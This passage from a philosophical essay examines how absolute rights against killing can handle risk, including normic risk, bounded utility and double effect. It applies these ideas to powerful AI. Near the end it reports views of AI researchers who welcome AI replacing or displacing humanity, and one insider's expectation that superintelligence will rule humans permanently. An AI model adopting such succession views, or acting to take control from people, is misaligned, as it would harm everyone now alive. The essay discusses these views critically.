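Smith tentatively appeals to responsibility to explain why people would have a right against this sort of risk in particular. If the toaster starts a fatal fire, faulty wiring or a gas leak is partly to blame, so the man isn't fully responsible for the death. If he shoots somebody at roulette, he is fully responsible no matter how many revolvers he started with. This explanation fits the cases, but it mainly concerns deaths that happen, so it doesn't quite explain how he wrongs a neighbour who survives.

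A major advantage of the theory is that small normic risks to individuals don't add up to a large normic risk to the group. Harming somebody in a group means harming a particular member. So if it would be fairly normal for somebody in the group to be harmed, it must be fairly normal for some particular member to be harmed. Spreading a risk across more people therefore doesn't make it permissible. Joe may not send his missile to a random city, because the destruction of each of the ten cities would be equally normal.

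The same reasoning seems to extend to a series of acts, which would solve the agglomeration problem. If every wrongful conviction needs a special explanation, such as a lying witness or a laboratory mix-up, then a wrongful conviction somewhere in a million trials needs one too. The courts could then stay open without using up any risk budget.

A drawback of this view is that a harm can be abnormal and yet very likely. Suppose a high fence runs along the river and the law punishes trespassers. Anyone harmed by the chemical must have climbed the fence, which calls for explanation, so dumping it there may infringe nobody's right. But with so many people downstream, there could still be a 63 per cent chance that somebody climbs over and is harmed. Smith accepts that dumping in the river could then be morally preferable to dumping in the pond, and adds that the victim would be partly responsible.

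A case without trespassers is harder for Smith's theory. Suppose a chemical plant carries out a million operations next to one man's house. Each would kill him only if two safety systems failed together, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. His death would always need a special explanation, so on Smith's theory the plant might never infringe his right, even though he will probably die. That can't be correct, because if the plant ran for long enough, his survival would need explaining instead.

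Smith mentions that people could have both a right against high normic risk and a right against a high probability of harm. Recognizing both would protect the man next to the plant, but it would also bring back the probability threshold and the problem of risks that add up.

Smith's theory also has trouble with harms that are improbable but perfectly normal. Suppose a city puts a medicine in its water supply to stop an epidemic, and the medicine kills one person in ten million. If the deaths are pure chance, like the position of the bullet, every resident faces the highest possible normic risk and the city infringes everyone's right. If they result from a rare allergy that no test can detect, they have a special explanation and the city may infringe nobody's right. The residents have little reason to care which is true. Smith could say that the epidemic justifies the infringement, since his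 theory doesn't require rights to be absolute. An absolutist who adopted his measure of risk might have to let the epidemic continue.

### When the risk leads to a death

Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that people who are killed still have a separate complaint about having been put at risk. If the man at roulette had killed his neighbour, she would have that complaint as well as a much larger one about the killing. Lazar describes a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building for an ordinary commercial purpose and kills Bruce, who is trapped inside. In one version, a check has found no sign of life and the chance that anyone is there is 1 per cent. In the other, Allie hears a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 80 per cent.

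Lazar thinks that the killing with an 80 per cent risk is worse than the less risky one even in light of all the facts, because the risk as Allie saw it is one of those facts. A natural alternative is that the two killings are equally bad in light of all the facts, though Allie is more to blame when the risk is 80 per cent, or acts wrongly on her evidence only then.

His first argument is about respect. If she goes ahead with an 80 per cent chance of killing somebody, she treats the profits as worth at least 0.8 of an innocent life. If the chance is 1 per cent, she need only treat them as worth 0.01 of a life. That may still insult Bruce, but much less.

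The second argument is about security, which Lazar defines as avoiding wrongful harm reliably and not just by luck. By going ahead at an 80 per cent risk, Allie shows that she would also do so at any lower risk, so Bruce's survival depends much more on luck. If another man, Charlie, had faced the same risk and survived, she would have damaged his security as much as Bruce's.

This explains how the man playing Russian roulette wrongs his neighbour even though the chamber is empty and she survives. It also implies that some pure risks wrong nobody. If the building is empty and there was never any chance of someone being inside, Allie is reckless but has no victim. Lazar also thinks that ordinary driving doesn't wrong pedestrians if the driver takes proper care, because people would agree to share such risks.

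Lazar doesn't think a risk becomes less serious when it is spread over several people. Suppose Allie knows there is an 80 per cent chance that one of ten people is in the building, and each is equally likely to be there. Bruce, one of the ten, then faces only an 8 per cent risk, but Lazar thinks that if Bruce dies, Allie wrongs him as much as if he were the only person who could have been there. Lazar says he has no settled view about this, but the example counts against a separate risk threshold for each person.

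Lazar argues that someone can act wrongly without being to blame, in reply to a possible objection that his account is really about blame. If somebody secretly gave Allie a drug that made her reckless, she might be blameless for going ahead at an 80 per cent risk, but she would show Bruce the same disrespect. This seems right, but the argument about security has a weak point. An Allie who faces a 1 per cent risk might also have gone ahead at 80 per cent. If security depends on what other people are disposed to do, Bruce is no safer with her than with the Allie who hears the voice. Lazar is inclined to say that her disposition reflects badly on her character and not on her act, though he admits that the question is difficult.

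For a moderate deontologist, Lazar's view affects how much good a killing must do to be justified. In one of his examples, intentionally killing an innocent person counts as −100 if the killer is certain of the victim's innocence. As the killer becomes more confident that the victim is an attacker who may be killed, the figure shrinks steadily towards −50. With a 50 per cent chance of innocence, killing an innocent victim counts as −75, so the expected disvalue is 0.5 × 75 = 37.5. Without Lazar's adjustment it would be 0.5 × 100 = 50. A goal worth 40 would therefore justify the killing with the adjustment but not without it. The probability counts twice, because it affects both the chance that the killing is wrongful and how wrongful it would be. Absolutists can agree that some violations are worse than others, but they can't accept that any goal, however valuable, justifies one.

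### Endangering as a different kind of act

These sums are an example of what Tenenbaum calls the multiplicative model, in which the rightness of an act depends on probabilities multiplied by values. He thinks most deontologists should reject it, and he uses a story about a truck driver to explain why it is tempting. The driver can save days by crossing farmland, but children play there and are too short for him to see from his cab. He may not cross just to sell his wheat. He also may not cross during the school holidays, when more children are about, even if he is carrying food to a famine. But at harvest time, when farmers strictly keep the children away, he ought to take the food across.

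Tenenbaum argues that the story supports only the claim that raising the risk to the children can't turn a forbidden trip into a permissible one. This is weaker than the claim it seems to support, that there must be an exchange rate between the danger to the children and the need for food. A consequentialist has a reason to multiply an outcome's value by its probability, because she wants as much good as possible. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful isn't trying to maximize anything. If there is a 10 per cent chance that what he says is a lie, it doesn't follow that he shows a tenth as much disrespect as a certain lie would.

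Tenenbaum thinks instead that risk changes which act a person performs, so he has separate rules for killing, endangering and imposing trivial risks, even though small changes in probability can turn one kind of act into another. The man at roulette has endangered his neighbour, which is wrong whether or not the gun goes off. But Tenenbaum doesn't regard endangering as an entirely separate evil, because we can explain what is wrong with it only by mentioning the death that might have followed.

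Tenenbaum also uses a rescue case against the multiplicative model. Three people are drowning in each of two bays, and a man in a boat can reach only one bay. His chance of arriving in time is 98 per cent if he goes right and 97 per cent if he goes left. Tenenbaum thinks the man may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, and that the same holds for twenty people in each bay. That is plausible for small numbers. With 10,000 people in each bay, however, tossing the coin would lead to 50 more deaths on average, and it is much harder to believe that the probabilities don't matter.

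Tenenbaum's best case against a separate threshold for each person involves a virus. If a man drives to buy running shoes, his car will release a virus that passes rapidly from person to person until it reaches and kills the one person who isn't immune at that moment. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which is surely low enough to ignore on a shopping trip, but someone will almost certainly die. Clearly the man must not drive. Tenenbaum's explanation is that if the risk comes about, a particular victim will have a claim against the man, and he knew there would be such a victim. Smith's theory also implies that he must not drive, because the virus has to stop with someone and no one person's death would need more explanation than another's.

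Smith's theory may also offer a way to tell when a person is endangering somebody, which Tenenbaum's lacks. It can explain why Tenenbaum, a terrible shot, endangers a man by firing at him but not by driving him home. On Smith's theory, firing endangers the man because a bullet hitting the person it was aimed at needs no special explanation, even when the shooter has poor aim.

### The legal right to life

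Human-rights law also recognizes that a person can survive a violation of the right to life. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated the right to life of a man whom police had wounded in a chase, because they had used potentially lethal force without adequate safeguards. The UN Human Rights Committee, in *General comment No. 36*, interprets the main UN treaty on civil and political rights as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. According to the Committee, a state can fail in this duty even if nobody dies. But the legal right isn't absolute, because the treaty forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and killing in self-defence can be lawful. These rules also don't set a probability at which a risk becomes a violation. When police fail to protect a particular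 person from an attacker, the European court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this test is too narrow for grave threats to whole populations. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a failure to prevent serious and irreversible harm, and conclude that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction even if experts can't agree on the probability. Many of their precedents concern pollution, climate change and dangerous industrial sites, so a court might not extend them to AI. The duty would fall on states, since human-rights law doesn't yet bind companies directly.

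## Can decision theory represent absolute rights?

The limits on risk discussed so far all rest on judgements about cases, such as the skiers, the revolvers and the ambulance. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, distrusts this method because psychologists have found that people's intuitions about risk are often naive or inconsistent. He compares moral philosophers to early mapmakers, who guessed at distances until trigonometry allowed them to calculate. Decision theory might similarly allow an absolutist to calculate an answer for any case. He would need to assign utilities so that no benefit could make up for a killing, but a large enough benefit could make up for a small risk of one.

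The most common way to represent an absolute right not to be killed is to give a killing a utility of minus infinity. No finite benefit can make up for that, but a billionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so an act that might kill somebody has the same expected utility as one that certainly will. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease. The chance that the drug itself kills the patient is 20 per cent for one, 1 per cent for another and one in 100 million for the last. The doctor should obviously use the safest, but all three tie at minus infinity, so expected utility theory permits any of them. Since nearly every act carries some risk of killing somebody, this model permits nearly everything.

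### Putting rights first in a pair of numbers

Lexicographic utility avoids infinity by giving each outcome a pair of numbers. For an absolutist, the first number measures violations of rights and the second measures everything else, including lives saved. An act's expected utility is also a pair, with each number calculated separately. The act with the higher first number is better, and the second number matters only if there is a tie. If a killing counts as (−1, 0), the three drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor must use the safest.

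People can accept this ranking without believing that a life is infinitely more valuable than a headache. Smith suggests that a headache matters morally only once people have taken proper precautions against causing a death. Lee-Stronach finds a similar idea in Kant, who thought that even happiness has value only in a person with a good will.

The main problem is that people must minimize the chance of a violation, whatever else they lose. Suppose an ambulance driver can save five patients but has one chance in ten million of killing a pedestrian on the way. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 5) and staying parked scores (0, 0), so he must stay parked. The same would be true if he could save five million. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes a man called Gary who reasons like this about driving to work and stays at home until he starves. The second number affects the choice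 only if two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

The pair also fails to represent Nozick's side constraints, which forbid killing one person to avoid killing more. If the first number counts all the killings an agent will ever commit, he should kill one person now to avoid killing two later. Lee-Stronach accepts that a lexical theory can trade considerations of the same rank against each other, and he uses this to defend his view about small risks.

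### Leaving out the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach's solution to the problem of excessive caution is to leave out de minimis risks, those small enough to ignore in a decision. In his main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She puts the safety of pedestrians first and the enjoyment of passengers second. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would reduce safety by 1,000 units. If she keeps the old limit, people will grow complacent, and there is a 45 per cent chance of carelessness, which would reduce safety by only 2 units. The expected losses are 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, so she must keep the old limit however much passengers would enjoy going faster. But if she ignores the 0.1 per cent chance, raising the limit has no expected loss of safety, so she should raise it.

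He thinks different decisions call for different thresholds. The official should use whichever threshold would best protect pedestrians if she followed it as a general rule, given her limited time and evidence. If she stopped to consider every conspiracy theory, for example, she would make worse decisions about safety.

This is a better reason for a threshold than most, because it comes from the aim of respecting the constraint. But it justifies ignoring a risk only when thinking about the risk would do more harm than good, and here the official has already calculated it. By her own figures, raising the limit is slightly more dangerous. She ignores the danger only because it is concentrated in one unlikely outcome. Lee-Stronach concedes that decision-makers more capable than us might handle tiny probabilities without difficulty, and would then lack this reason for ignoring them.

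### Boris and Doris

Barrington objects that whether a possibility is small enough to ignore depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In his example, Boris and Doris are military commanders who want to test identical missiles, and each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians. They ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3 per cent. Each missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. If Boris's goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he can't ignore the danger and must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2 per cent, so she ignores both and fires. She could ignore any danger this way if it divided into enough different outcomes.

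Doris could use a lower threshold because she has more outcomes to consider. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is just safe enough for him to ignore the risk of an accident. Someone then offers Morris a free lottery ticket that will win one of a thousand different prizes if the test goes well. Each successful outcome is now very improbable, so he has to lower his threshold to take any of them into account. The accident then counts too, so the free ticket has made it wrong for him to run a test that was permissible before.

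Lee-Stronach's slightly different rule is to ignore a possibility if it is much less likely than the most likely alternative. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 per cent of the most likely alternative's probability. If an accident has a 0.2 per cent chance and success has a 99.8 per cent chance, the accident falls below the cut-off and is ignored. But if we split success into two equally likely versions, the accident is about 0.4 per cent as likely as either, so it has to be counted.

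The simplest solution is to consider the probability that the act will kill anyone, which is 0.4 per cent for both Boris and Doris. But Barrington thinks that ignoring small risks is still a mistake. In another of his examples, a clinician ignores any risk below one in 500,000. A dose of vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of being fatally defective. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose bright pink and makes it a hundred times as dangerous, but the risk is still only one in a million. If she ignores both risks, she has no reason to avoid injecting her patient with the pink dose.

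Ignoring a possibility also distorts other choices that depend on it. Suppose a man has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is at home, and there is a 1 in 365 chance that the housemate is at home tonight. If he ignores that chance, he is permitted to play. But suppose a friend also offers him a bet in which he wins $1 billion if the housemate is at home and loses a penny if not. If he treats the chance as zero, he must turn down this very good bet.

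Barrington's solution is to rule out acts that are too likely to violate duties or would violate them too seriously. The next step is to choose the best of the remaining acts, counting every small risk. This gives the right answer about the pink vaccine and the bet. But it closely resembles the earlier limit on the expected number of killings, which forbade a vaccine that would kill ten people and save millions.

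### Ignoring only abnormal harms

Smith wants to keep de minimis risks but doesn't think they should be defined by low probability. He imagines someone choosing a pill for a friend with a headache, at random from a pile of ten million that are all painkillers except for ten poisoned ones. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in five million. The chance of picking some poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so if we count the poisoned pills separately, we ignore all ten. If we also count the painkillers separately, we ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to calculate with.

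Smith therefore applies his normic account, on which the risk of a harm is small if the harm would need a special explanation. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no more explanation than picking any other. So nobody may give someone a randomly picked pill to cure a headache, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. A fatal crash on a short, careful drive to the pharmacy would need explaining, so a friend may drive there for painkillers. Smith proves that once the possibilities are divided finely enough, dividing them further never changes the answer.

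This solves the technical problem, but an abnormal harm can still be very likely, like the death of the man who lives beside the chemical plant. Smith finds this troubling and leaves it for another occasion. He stresses that his theory allows people to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't oblige them to. But the man beside the plant needs a rule that forbids its owners to ignore the danger.

### A ceiling on the value of doing good

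Another approach, bounded utility, counts every risk but puts a ceiling on the value of doing good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach proposed a theory of this kind in "Axiological Absolutism and Risk" (2019), and Black discusses the general strategy in "Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk" (2020). Each extra life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling, *b*, without reaching it. Killing an innocent person subtracts *d*, which is larger than *b*, so no number of lives saved can make up for a killing, even though all these values are finite.

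The highest acceptable risk follows from this. Suppose an act does an amount of good worth *g* and has a probability *p* of killing one person. Its expected utility is *g* − *pd*. Doing nothing scores 0, so the act is better only if *p* is less than *g*/*d*. Since *g* is always less than *b*, the risk must always be less than *b*/*d*. If *b* is 100 and *d* is 1,000, no amount of good can justify a 10 per cent risk of killing someone. (This assumes that the act does its good whether or not it kills. If a killing would also prevent the good, the limit is *b*/(*b* + *d*), or about 9.1 per cent.)

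To see how the limit works below 10 per cent, suppose that saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10), one of many formulas with a ceiling of 100.

| Lives saved | Value of saving them | Risk of killing one person that this could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | up to 5% |
| 90 | 90 | up to 9% |
| 990 | 99 | up to 9.9% |
| 1 billion | just under 100 | just under 10% |

The required benefit rises smoothly, so an act no longer switches from easily justified to absolutely forbidden at a single point. The theory ranks the pink vaccine as worse than the clear one and gives the same answer for Boris and Doris. It also accounts for how many people might die. If each killing counts as a loss of 1,000, a chance of killing a million people has to be below one in ten million.

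With these figures, though, no act is permissible if its expected death toll is above 0.1, whatever its benefits. The vaccine that would kill about ten people has 10,000 counted against it, and the lives it saves can never count for more than 100. An absolutist could allow the vaccine by raising *b* or lowering *d*, but would then also have to allow much higher risks to a single person.

### Why should the thousandth life count for less?

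The most obvious problem with the ceiling, as Smith points out, is that it values some people's wellbeing more than others'. In the table, saving ten people can justify a 5 per cent risk of killing someone. Suppose a rescuer is going to save 990 people anyway and could save another 1,000 by taking a slightly riskier route. Saving them would raise the value of the rescue only from 99 to 99.5, so it could justify at most an extra 0.05 per cent risk. The additional 1,000 people could reasonably ask why their lives together count for a hundredth as much as those of the first ten.

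The ceiling can even distort choices that threaten nobody's rights. Under the same formula, saving 100 people for certain has a value of 90.9, while a 90 per cent chance of saving a billion people has a value slightly below 90. Lee-Stronach avoids this by applying the ceiling only when the good competes with a constraint. But almost every act has some chance of violating a constraint, so it is hard to see when the good would not compete with one.

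Barrington has a more startling example, with separate ceilings for saving lives and for lesser goods such as money. Saving one life is worth a million units, and saving any number is worth at most five million. A dollar is worth one unit. Gary, now the president of a charity, will save five million people by turning up to work. If he spends an extra dollar on the journey, he will save one more. But the lives after the first must be worth less than 0.8 units each on average, and the last is worth much less, so under these values he should keep the dollar.

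An absolutist about killing can avoid this result by adding up all the benefits, including money, before applying the ceiling, so that a life is always worth more than a dollar. Barrington would object that saving lives no longer takes absolute priority over money, but someone who believes only in an absolute right not to be killed doesn't need that priority. The case of the rescuer's 1,000 extra people is a harder problem.

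The right choice can also depend on whether good deeds are counted together or separately. Lee-Stronach considers a donor who can give $1,000 either to cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5, or to a badly run charity with a 1 per cent chance of saving a life worth 10. Curing the headaches is better, because the donation to the charity has an expected value of only 0.1. Then the donor gets another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the ceiling, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so the donor should give to the charity. If they don't count, the donor should cure more headaches.

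Neither answer works in general. If the count restarts with every gift, the same money does more good in monthly instalments than all at once. If it never restarts, the value of curing a headache today depends on how many headaches people have already cured. Lee-Stronach considers Lazar's suggestion that it matters whether a second gift would go to the same people while somebody else still hasn't had any help.

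That doesn't settle what an absolutist should say about rescues of different people. Suppose he can save 99 groups of ten people, one after another, and each rescue carries a risk of just under 5 per cent of killing a bystander. If each rescue counts separately, he may carry out all of them, although he is more than 99 per cent likely to kill at least one person. But he may not save all 990 people in a single operation that carries even a 10 per cent risk of killing a bystander. This is the agglomeration problem again, and the ceiling does not solve it.

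### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney derives a threshold without a figure for how bad a violation is, using stochastic dominance, a principle that is very hard to reject. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The tails ticket doesn't always do better, since the coin may land heads. But both tickets have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket has any chance of paying $2. Nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer the heads ticket.

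Tarsney applies this to the man who may have promised to help his friend paint her house on the day of the big game. An absolutist about promises thinks keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the man made no promise, he would have more fun at the game than painting. Suppose there is exactly a 50 per cent chance that he promised.

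| Chance of an outcome at least as good as: | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| painting when he made no promise | 100% | 50% |
| seeing the game when he made no promise | 50% | 50% |
| keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, so he must paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the middle level and painting has a 49 per cent chance. Neither option then dominates the other, and the principle lets him go to the game. The threshold for having to paint drops to 40 per cent if there is one chance in three that his team will lose and he would then enjoy the game less than painting.

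The argument also covers doubt about whether the constraint exists. In a variant, the man knows that he agreed to help, but he did so while on strong painkillers after an operation and isn't sure that such a promise is binding. The table would be the same, because only the overall probability that going to the game would be wrong matters. If someone were 60 per cent sure that a constraint covered a certain kind of act, and there was an independent 80 per cent chance that his act would be of that kind, the overall probability would be 48 per cent, just under the threshold.

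Tarsney doesn't think 50 per cent is all the caution that morality could require. He regards dominance as a minimum, to which deontologists may add stricter rules for serious wrongs such as killing. (Some Catholic theologians held a similar view, called probabiliorism, on which a morally doubtful act is permissible only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.)

The argument works less well for killing than for promises. It assumes that keeping a promise is a supremely good outcome, not merely the absence of a bad one. A person who doesn't shoot a stranger usually hasn't achieved anything of supreme value. If not shooting is merely neutral, and shooting would do some good if the stranger were a murderer, then shooting has a better chance of a good result unless the stranger is certainly innocent. Dominance would then allow a 99 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. Tarsney notes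 that the assumption is unnecessary if the agent is uncertain enough about the other things that affect the value of his options. The threshold can then be far below 50 per cent, and it falls further for more serious violations. But the threshold would depend on how uncertain the agent is about other matters, and it seems odd for a stranger's right to life to depend on that.

Tarsney avoids the agglomeration problem by applying the dominance test only to single choices, because he thinks a combination of choices has no prospects of its own to compare. But this leaves him with the odd verdict about killing both skiers with one bullet.

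### The moderate alternative

Huemer's alternative is to give up absolutism for the moderate view, on which enough good can outweigh a constraint. A probability *p* of violating a constraint of weight *W* then has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose a killing has the same weight as saving 100 lives. If a skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, the risk in shooting him has the same weight as saving 0.08 × 100 = 8 lives. The shot saves ten, so the man should fire. For both skiers, the risk has the same weight as saving 16 lives, and shooting them saves 20, however many bullets he uses. Dividing the possibilities more finely makes no difference, because the parts add up to the same total.

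The bounded view uses the same multiplication as moderate deontology, with *d* in place of *W*, but Lee-Stronach says that it forbids trading a life for any number of headaches while allowing trades between the *chances* of saving a life and curing headaches. He has also proved that the ceiling is essential. If all values are finite, each benefit counts the same whatever else happens, and people maximize expected value, then enough good can justify any violation.

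The bounded view is therefore a form of absolutism, as defined here, as long as *b* is no larger than *d*. But this may make little difference in practice. Suppose *d* is 1,000, *b* is 999 and the value of saving lives rises towards *b* as in the table. Nobody may kill an innocent person for certain, however many lives it would save, but anyone may run a 99 per cent risk of killing one to save a little more than 1,100 others. If *b* were 1,001, the theory would count as moderate, but it would be almost the same, since it would allow killing an innocent person for certain only to save more than 10,000 people. The bounded view gives people real protection only if *b* is much smaller than *d*, and an absolutist who wants that protection has to accept that the thousandth life saved counts for very little.

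The moderate view avoids this drawback, but Tarsney finds it less attractive than either utilitarianism or absolutism, because it is more complicated in order to fit some doubtful intuitions.

Huemer raises a different problem for moderates in "A Paradox for Weak Deontology" (2009). Two prisoners are being tortured with electric current. A woman who works at the prison can't turn off the machines, but she can reach two dials. One slightly increases the first prisoner's pain and reduces the second's by twice as much. The other does the reverse. Most deontologists think it is wrong to harm one person to give another a somewhat larger benefit, so it seems wrong to turn either dial. But if she turns both, each prisoner suffers less than before, so two acts that each seem wrong together make up something that is plainly right.

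Suppose that harming someone counts ten times as much as helping someone. Turning one dial causes one unit of pain and relieves two, so it scores −10 + 2 = −8. Adding the scores for two such acts gives −16. But if she turns both dials as a single act, she harms nobody and relieves one unit of pain for each prisoner, which scores +2.

The moderate can reply that she should treat the two turns as one act. That is convincing if she turns the dials together, but less so if she turns one today and plans to turn the other next week. The same difficulty arises for risks. Suppose one safety rule raises the risk of death in the north of a country by one percentage point and lowers it in the south by two, and a second rule does the same with the regions swapped. If a killing has ten times the weight of a life saved, each rule is wrong on its own, though the two together make everybody safer. A moderate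 legislator therefore also must decide which acts to count together, as the absolutist did with the two skiers.

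## Does it matter that an AI transition risks deaths and does not aim at them?

The theories discussed so far mostly count a chance of killing against an act whether or not the agent wants anybody to die. An absolutist could instead forbid only intended killing. The absolutist could then have zero tolerance for violations without forbidding ordinary life, since the shopper doesn't intend anyone's death. The rule would also seem to permit most plans for building very powerful AI, because few people who accept a risk of mass death want anyone to die.

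### The doctrine of double effect

The proposal relies on the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that one act can have two effects, and that a man who strikes an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the blow kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional Catholic version, on which a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

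1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The agent has a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

The usual illustration compares two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that his bombs will also kill civilians. A terror bomber attacks civilians to weaken the enemy's will to fight. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, the doctrine condemns the terror bomber and may permit the tactical one. Its traditional Catholic form forbids intentionally killing an innocent person for any purpose. Moderates can accept the weaker form mentioned earlier, which makes intended harm harder to justify than foreseen harm but doesn't rule it out.

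Huemer explains why this might help an absolutist deal with risk. The tactical bomber may not know whether he will kill a civilian, but he seems to know what he is trying to do. If the constraint concerns only his intentions, his uncertainty about where the bombs will land can't make him violate it.

### Can people be sure of their own intentions?

Jackson and Smith doubt that anybody can be absolutely certain what he intends. A pilot who hates the enemy, for example, might unconsciously want to kill civilians. Huemer adds that the objection doesn't require unconscious intentions to exist, because zero tolerance forbids the pilot to fly if there is even a small chance that he has one. But Huemer thinks the absolutist could deal with this by counting only conscious intentions.

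That seems a reasonable solution for one pilot, but it is harder to apply to a company. One engineer may hope to cure cancer while a colleague on the same system hopes that machines will replace people. Outsiders can't even agree on what a company's leader wants. In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied that he or the company favoured handing control of humanity's future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders of the company, suggest otherwise. That dispute is about power, not killing, but a rule about intended killing would lead to similar disputes.

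### The bomber who doesn't care

Huemer thinks a more serious objection is that people may be unsure whether the person they mean to harm is innocent. In one of Lazar's examples, Allie, the demolition worker, hears over her radio that a sniper in her building is shooting people at a rally. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle at the crowd, so she blows up the building and kills him. The man was actually holding a camera with a long lens. Allie was 99 per cent sure that he was the sniper, but she certainly intended to kill him.

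This leaves the absolutist with the same three options. Under zero tolerance, for example, Allie would have to let the shooting continue unless she was completely certain.

He might say that the rule covers only people who intend to harm someone *innocent*. Allie was trying to kill a sniper, so she didn't break it. Huemer tests this version with a case he calls Terror Bomber. A pilot bombs a city full of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, which will save many more people than the bombing kills. Afterwards he admits that he intentionally killed people he believed were innocent, but denies that he intended to harm the innocent. Their innocence was no part of his reason for bombing them, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had turned out to be a soldier.

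The pilot is right that he doesn't intentionally harm the innocent, on each of the three accounts of intentional action that Huemer considers. An act might count as intentionally harming the innocent because the agent specifically intends to harm innocent people, because his plans can't fully succeed unless the act harms them, or because harming them is part of his reason for acting. None of these is true of the pilot. But the doctrine is supposed to condemn terror bombing if it condemns anything, so his defence must fail. Huemer expects supporters of the doctrine to reply that it is enough if the pilot intends to harm certain people and has good reason to believe that they are innocent. The absolutist then faces the problem of risk again, because he has to say how probable their innocence must be.

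This is a powerful objection to using double effect in courts or wars. It matters less for AI, because hardly any of the people an AI transition might kill have done anything that could make killing them permissible. The uncertainty is about whether they will die. The harder question for AI policies is whether someone can excuse himself by saying that he doesn't care.

### The place of human deaths in plans for AI

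A government could try to bring about an AI-run future by killing people, for example by sending armed drones to clear a region whose land and water it wanted for data centres. The doctrine forbids this absolutely, since the deaths would be a means to an end. The best-known supporters of AI succession don't propose anything like this.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, points out that nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. This includes most people who believe the world would be better without humans. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, thinks humanity should die out, but only by having no more children.

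The disagreement about succession is mainly about what would come after the deaths. Some opponents say they prefer their own kind, just as parents prefer their own children. Some supporters reply that they feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to future AIs. An absolutist about killing doesn't need to take a side, because the right not to be killed belongs to the people alive now and doesn't depend on whether their successors would be better. Defining "humanity" broadly enough to include intelligent machines, as some philosophers do, wouldn't change this. If the machines killed everyone now alive, humanity in that sense would survive, but about eight billion people would still have been killed.

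Some people involved in building AI expect humans to lose control of the future, though they don't want this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man at one of the big AI companies. He thought that nobody could now stop the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that it would then rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He therefore foresees the loss of human power as nearly certain and treats mass death as a risk to avoid.

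Others accept the same risk more happily. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One guest, a biologist, wanted to merge humans with AI and let it direct its own evolution, and accepted that not all humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if nobody survived. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in a sense live on.

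He isn't the only AI researcher to say such things. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), as saying that succession to AI is inevitable. Sutton thinks AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

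It isn't always clear whether a remark of this kind is about death. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a bootloader being a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought he meant that AI should replace humanity. But a bootloader doesn't have to be destroyed after it has started the larger program.

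Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI succession but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. If this killed the people left behind, those victims would have the same complaint as people killed by an AI successor.

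### Is indifference an excuse?

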